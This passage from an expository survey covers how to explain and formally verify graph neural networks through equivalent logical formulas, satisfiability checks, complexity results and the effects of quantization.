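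These are good reasons to use the tree, but they don't make it a faithful explanation of the GNN. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on 20% of inputs if they make their mistakes on different inputs. Wherever the tree is right and the GNN is wrong, the tree misdescribes the GNN. Morris and Horrocks make the related point that rules from such a tree are not provably sound, because the tree and the GNN are not equivalent.

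Approximate rules are enough for a rough idea of what an existing network responds to. Guaranteeing that the network will never reject a certain kind of case requires a sound rule, and getting one has usually meant training the network with restricted weights from the start.

### Formulas too long to read

Even when an equivalent formula exists, it may be too long to read. Nunn and Schwarzentruber's translation is fast only because it stores each subformula once and refers back to it. For a network with three layers and vectors of 64 numbers, it produces 192 inequalities, each with up to 128 counts or truth values, plus a final inequality for the classification. Without references to stored subformulas, the formula for a single entry of the last layer can mention the original labels 128³ (about 2 million) times.

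Datalog has the same problem. Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau prove that certain monotonic networks with scoring functions have an equivalent Datalog program. The program consists of all the sound rules up to a certain size, and finding them means listing every candidate and testing it. For a two-layer network with max aggregation, 14 kinds of edge and vectors of 50 numbers, the size limit allows rules in which one variable has 1,400 neighbours, each with 700 of its own. In their experiments, Morris and colleagues searched only for rules with one or two conditions.

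Decision trees can grow even faster. *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) considers algorithms that, like a GNN, repeat a local step l times. A single decision tree for all l steps can have depth r^l, where r depends on the complexity of one step, and the complexity of learning the tree can be on the order of 2^(r^l). For r = 3 and l = 3, the depth is 27 and the learning complexity is about 134 million. The paper therefore keeps the repeated step as part of the explanation instead of unrolling it.

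The length also depends on the logic, as it did for single-precision networks. In a logic that can compare weighted counts, r + 2b ≥ 1,000 is a single condition, but in existential-positive GML it becomes 501 cases joined by "or", one for each value of b from 0 to 500.

Trained networks may still have short formulas. For the LUBM networks, sound rules with a single condition explained many predictions. But the matching theorems guarantee only that a formula exists, so we need experiments to find out whether a particular network has a readable one.

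### What a network computes and how

A formula equivalent to a network describes which answers the network gives, but not how it computes them. Suppose every node is red or blue, and two networks compute "x has a red neighbour". One counts the red neighbours, and the other counts all the neighbours and subtracts the blue ones. The same formula is equivalent to both networks, so we cannot tell from it which method a network uses.

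For many purposes this doesn't matter. Someone may want to know why a system recommended a person, or whether it treats everything as a publication. These questions are about the system's answers, so a sound rule is enough to settle them without any knowledge of the internal steps.

The method does matter if someone later changes the network. Suppose an engineer converts both networks to the bfloat16 format, in which a running sum of 1s stops increasing at 256, and x has one red neighbour and 299 blue ones. The first network counts one red neighbour and outputs "true". In the second, the count of all neighbours and the count of blue ones both stop at 256, so their difference is 0 and the network outputs "false". The engineer could not have predicted this difference from the formula for the original networks, because it was the same for both.

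Nunn and Schwarzentruber's translation preserves the method because it has one inequality for each entry of each layer, but this also makes it as large as the network. Simplifying it to "x has a red neighbour" makes it readable by removing the steps that distinguish the two networks.

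## Checking a network on every possible graph

Testing a network on a million graphs can reveal mistakes, but it can't show that there are none, because there are infinitely many graphs. If a logic matches the network, we can check all graphs at once. We write a formula that is true at exactly the nodes that the network accepts but that break some requirement, then check whether the formula is *satisfiable*, meaning true at some node of some graph. If it is, that graph is a counterexample; otherwise, the network meets the requirement on every graph.

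### From a requirement to a formula

Take the requirement that the network accepts a node only if the node has a red neighbour. Suppose the network has one layer, which computes σ(r − b), where r and b are the numbers of red and blue neighbours and σ is the truncated ReLU, and it accepts a node if the result is 1. Writing #Red for the number of red neighbours, the network accepts exactly the nodes where #Red − #Blue ≥ 1. A violation is a node that satisfies

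(#Red − #Blue ≥ 1) ∧ (#Red = 0).

Setting #Red to 0 in the first part gives −#Blue ≥ 1, which is impossible because a node can't have a negative number of blue neighbours. So the requirement holds on every graph.

Now suppose training had produced a bias of 1, so that the layer computes σ(r − b + 1). The first part becomes #Red − #Blue + 1 ≥ 1. A node with no neighbours satisfies both parts, so the network accepts it. Testing may never reveal this if every test graph is connected and has at least two nodes.

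With more layers, the counts refer to neighbours that satisfy conditions on their own neighbours, and so on, so we need a general procedure. *A Logic for Reasoning about Aggregate-Combine Graph Neural Networks* (Nunn, Sälzer and colleagues, 2024) gives one for local networks with sums, truncated ReLU and whole-number weights. Its logic, K#, builds formulas from colours, "not", "or" and inequalities ξ ≥ 0. The expression ξ is a sum of whole numbers, truth values [φ] and neighbour counts #φ, each multiplied by a whole number. The formulas φ can themselves contain inequalities.

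In their example, a network should recommend people who have at least one musician friend and at most a third of whose friends play the tuba. With #⊤ for the number of all friends, this is the formula

R = (#Musician ≥ 1) ∧ (#⊤ ≥ 3 × #Tuba).

If A is the formula for the network, we can answer several questions by testing satisfiability:

| Question | Formula to test | The answer is yes if the formula is |
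|---|---|---|
| Does everyone the network recommends satisfy R? | A ∧ ¬R | unsatisfiable |
| Does the network recommend everyone who satisfies R? | R ∧ ¬A | unsatisfiable |
| Does the network recommend exactly the people who satisfy R? | (A ∧ ¬R) ∨ (R ∧ ¬A) | unsatisfiable |
| Can the network recommend someone who satisfies R? | A ∧ R | satisfiable |

If R is the formula of a second network, the third question asks whether the two networks always agree.

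### Translating in both directions

The translation from networks to K# comes from Nunn and Schwarzentruber's work on explanation. The formula's length is polynomial in the size of the network, so a fast method for testing formulas also gives a fast method for testing networks.

Nunn and colleagues turn a formula into a network by giving each subformula its own entry, as in the constructions for GML and Presburger quantifiers. For "φ or ψ", the network adds the entries for φ and ψ and applies σ to the sum.

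Whole-number weights keep every entry at 0 or 1. Benedikt and colleagues also allow fractions, which makes the formulas much longer. A single weight of 1/1,000,000 can produce 1,000,001 different values, and their translation describes each value separately, so they work directly with the network for their complexity results. Finding a logic that avoids this growth is on Schwarzentruber's list of open questions.

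### Searching one branch at a time

Benedikt and colleagues ask whether there is a graph in which a network accepts at least one node. Answering this question can also show whether every accepted node meets a requirement, because a second network can compute the formula for "accepted, but breaks the requirement". The requirement holds on every graph if the second network never accepts a node.

If a local network with L layers accepts some node, it also accepts the root of a tree of depth at most L, which we get by unravelling the graph from that node. So we only need to search through trees of depth at most L. There are still infinitely many of these, because a node can have any number of children.

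To limit the number of children, Benedikt and colleagues group them by *history*, the list of vectors a child has after each layer. Since a layer only adds up vectors, only the number of children with each history matters. These numbers must satisfy a system of linear equations and inequalities, with one for each entry of the parent's vectors. If the system has a solution in whole numbers, a known theorem guarantees one in which only a few histories occur and no number is too long to write down. We can replace the original children with this smaller selection without changing the parent's vectors.

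The algorithm guesses each node's colours and history and how many of its children have each history, then checks the children one at a time. It reuses the same memory for each child, so it stores only one path of at most L steps from the root at any time. It uses memory polynomial in the size of the network, but its running time can be exponential.

PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. For local networks with truncated ReLU, the satisfiability problem is *PSPACE-complete*, meaning it is in PSPACE and at least as hard as every other problem there. Nunn and colleagues independently proved PSPACE-completeness for whole-number weights and showed that it holds for all four questions in the table.

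If the number of layers is fixed, the problem is NP-complete, like Boolean satisfiability. This is true even for two layers and a graph with a single node. To encode a Boolean formula with m clauses, we use one colour for each variable and let the node have any combination of colours. The first layer computes, for each clause, whether at least one of its literals is true. The second adds up the m results, subtracts m − 1 and applies σ. The network accepts some node exactly when the formula has a solution. The difficulty here comes from the number of colour combinations, which is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, for 50 colours.

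### Networks that no algorithm can check

For some other kinds of network, the problem is *undecidable*, meaning no algorithm gives the right answer for every network of that kind. This table summarises Benedikt and colleagues' results for networks with sums and rational weights. NEXPTIME is the class of problems whose solutions we can check in exponential time.

| Network | Activation | Directed graphs, messages along outgoing edges only | Undirected graphs, or messages in both directions |
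|---|---|---|---|
| Local | truncated ReLU | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Local | any computable eventually constant function | decidable | decidable |
| Local | ReLU | NEXPTIME-complete | undecidable |
| Readout | truncated ReLU | open | undecidable |
| Readout | ReLU | undecidable | undecidable |

The undecidability proofs start from the result that no algorithm can determine, for every system of polynomial equations, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. Any such system can be broken down into equations of the forms u = 1, u = v + w and u = v × w. Benedikt and colleagues represent each variable by a group of nodes whose size is the variable's value, and build a readout network that accepts only if the group sizes satisfy the equations.

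For u = v × w, the network requires two things:

- Every v-node has edges to exactly as many u-nodes as there are w-nodes in the graph.
- Every u-node has an edge from exactly one v-node.

With two v-nodes and three w-nodes, each v-node must point to three u-nodes, and no two v-nodes can share one, so there are six u-nodes. The network needs the readout to count the w-nodes and to check that no node in the graph breaks the rules. It also needs to use incoming edges to check the second condition, so this proof doesn't work if messages pass only along outgoing edges.

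For ReLU networks, the problem is undecidable even without the readout. Nodes can pass counts of any size to their neighbours, so a node can compare numbers of two-step walks, and Benedikt and colleagues use this to encode polynomial equations again. The problem becomes decidable if a local ReLU network uses only outgoing edges. A layer can still produce infinitely many values, but Benedikt and colleagues describe the set of possible values with a formula of Presburger arithmetic.

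Undecidability doesn't prevent us from checking a particular network. We can go through all graphs in order of size, and if there is a violation, we will eventually find it. But if there is none, the search never ends, and there is no general method for deciding when to stop.

The results for directed graphs suggest a partial solution for local ReLU networks on undirected graphs. An undirected graph is a directed graph in which every edge has a partner in the opposite direction, so if no directed graph violates the requirement, no undirected graph does either. But a violation found on a directed graph may not occur on any undirected graph. For example, "x is red and has a neighbour with no red neighbours" is satisfiable on directed graphs, because a red node x can point to a node y that has no outgoing edges. It isn't satisfiable on undirected graphs, because x would itself be a red neighbour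 of y.

According to Benedikt and colleagues, one theorem in Sälzer and Lange's earlier paper, *Fundamental limits in formal verification of message-passing neural networks* (2023), proves that checking whether certain nodes can get a particular output is undecidable. Another proves decidability when the number of neighbours per node is limited. Sälzer and Lange's results use a different kind of requirement from those of Benedikt and colleagues, so neither set of results implies the other.

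A limit on neighbours helps when nodes have a fixed list of colours, because a local network can then encounter only finitely many unravellings. But there can still be too many to check one by one. With ten chemical elements and at most four neighbours per atom, there are up to 10,010 trees of depth 1 and about 4 × 10¹⁵ of depth 2.

### Numbers with a fixed number of bits

Real networks store each number in a fixed number of bits, so each vector has only finitely many possible values. *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard, 2025) studies local networks of this kind. Its method tries to build a graph that satisfies the formula, splitting into cases as it goes, until it succeeds or every case leads to a contradiction. The number of bits counts towards the size of the problem, so the memory needed is polynomial in that number too.

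*Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues, 2025) proves that finding a violation becomes NEXPTIME-complete when quantized networks have a readout. It proves the same for readout networks with whole-number weights, truncated ReLU and messages along outgoing edges, which settles part of the case that Benedikt and colleagues left open.

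A readout makes the problem harder because every node contributes to the same total, so we can no longer check one branch of a tree, forget it and move on to the next. The smallest counterexample can also be enormous. In the proof, a formula whose length is polynomial in n forces the graph to contain a grid of 2ⁿ by 2ⁿ nodes, which is more than a trillion nodes for n = 20. Each grid node stores its two coordinates as n bits each, and the formula requires one coordinate to increase by 1 when we move east and the other when we move north. The readout limits the number of grid nodes so that no position occurs twice.

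To prove that the problem is still decidable, Chernobrovkin and colleagues list every possible type of node, where a type assigns a value to each expression in the formula. They then write constraints on how many nodes of each type the graph contains and which types their neighbours have. With 8-bit numbers and 100 expressions, there can be up to 2⁸⁰⁰ types.

The proof assumes that overflowing numbers stay at the largest representable value instead of wrapping around, and that the network adds values in a fixed order. It also assumes that adding copies of a value gives the same result as counting the copies in the network's own arithmetic and multiplying the value by that count. Some fixed-point formats satisfy this last assumption, but floating-point formats don't. In bfloat16, for example, adding 1.5 four hundred times gives 512, while counting the copies gives 256, and 256 × 1.5 is 384.

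Chernobrovkin and colleagues also tested whether low-precision networks are accurate enough to be useful. Storing the weights of Barceló and colleagues' networks as 8-bit integers generally changed accuracy by no more than about one percentage point. But the theorem doesn't exactly describe the networks in this experiment, because it assumes a single number format throughout, while the software keeps the results of each operation in floating point.

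### Networks of practical size

A network with three layers and vectors of 64 numbers has 24,576 weights in its matrices, not counting a readout. If checking time grew exponentially with that number, no computer could finish the check.

Nobody has proved that a PSPACE-complete problem like this one needs more than polynomial time, and the classification describes only the hardest networks. Nunn and colleagues point out that many practical problems, such as checking a system against requirements about the order of events, are in PSPACE, and they suggest using heuristics to guide the search. Checking quantised networks with a readout, however, is NEXPTIME-complete. Such problems provably lie outside NP, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time.

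The usual way to make the task easier is to look only for small counterexamples. If the graphs have at most N nodes, finding a violation becomes NP-complete. Chernobrovkin and colleagues built a prototype for this case. It translates a trained network into a C program, adds the requirement, and checks the result with ESBMC, an existing tool for C programs. The running time rose dramatically even when the graphs went from one node to two.

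Each additional node adds variables for its features, sums and activations, and every ReLU splits the problem into two cases. With two layers of 32 ReLUs each, there are up to 2⁶⁴ combinations of cases for one node and 2¹²⁸ for two. Solvers can rule out many combinations without trying them, but the prototype's results suggest that this isn't enough. Chernobrovkin and colleagues describe the prototype as preliminary and say that a more efficient encoding would be a substantial contribution in itself.

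For now, the methods that cover all graphs are mainly theoretical, and this prototype covers only very small graphs. A violation on a two-node graph is a real error, but finding none doesn't rule out violations on larger graphs. The monotonic networks whose rules we can check on a few small graphs are much easier to verify, but their weights must be restricted.

### What a verified property covers

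A complete check covers every graph in the stated format, including graphs unlike anything in the training data. But it applies to only one set of weights and one kind of arithmetic. Anyone who retrains or compresses the network has to repeat the check.

For example, with exact arithmetic, the network that computes σ(r − b) accepts a node only if it has more red neighbours than blue. Converting the network to bfloat16 removes this guarantee, because the running total can stall and make the network accept a node with fewer red neighbours than blue. Every accepted node still has a red neighbour, because the total can't be positive without one.

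A network can also pass a check trivially. A network that rejects every node, for instance, passes the check that every node it accepts has a red neighbour. It therefore makes sense to also check that the network can accept the cases it should. Chernobrovkin and colleagues give the example of a network meant to recognise dogs in a graph of people and animals. One check is that everything it accepts is an animal. Another is that it can accept an animal with at most three legs, since some dogs have lost a leg.

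Someone still has to choose the requirements. Another of the paper's examples is that the network should classify every power plant serving more than a thousand users as essential. A network could meet this requirement on every possible graph and still classify a small plant as non-essential when its only user is a hospital.
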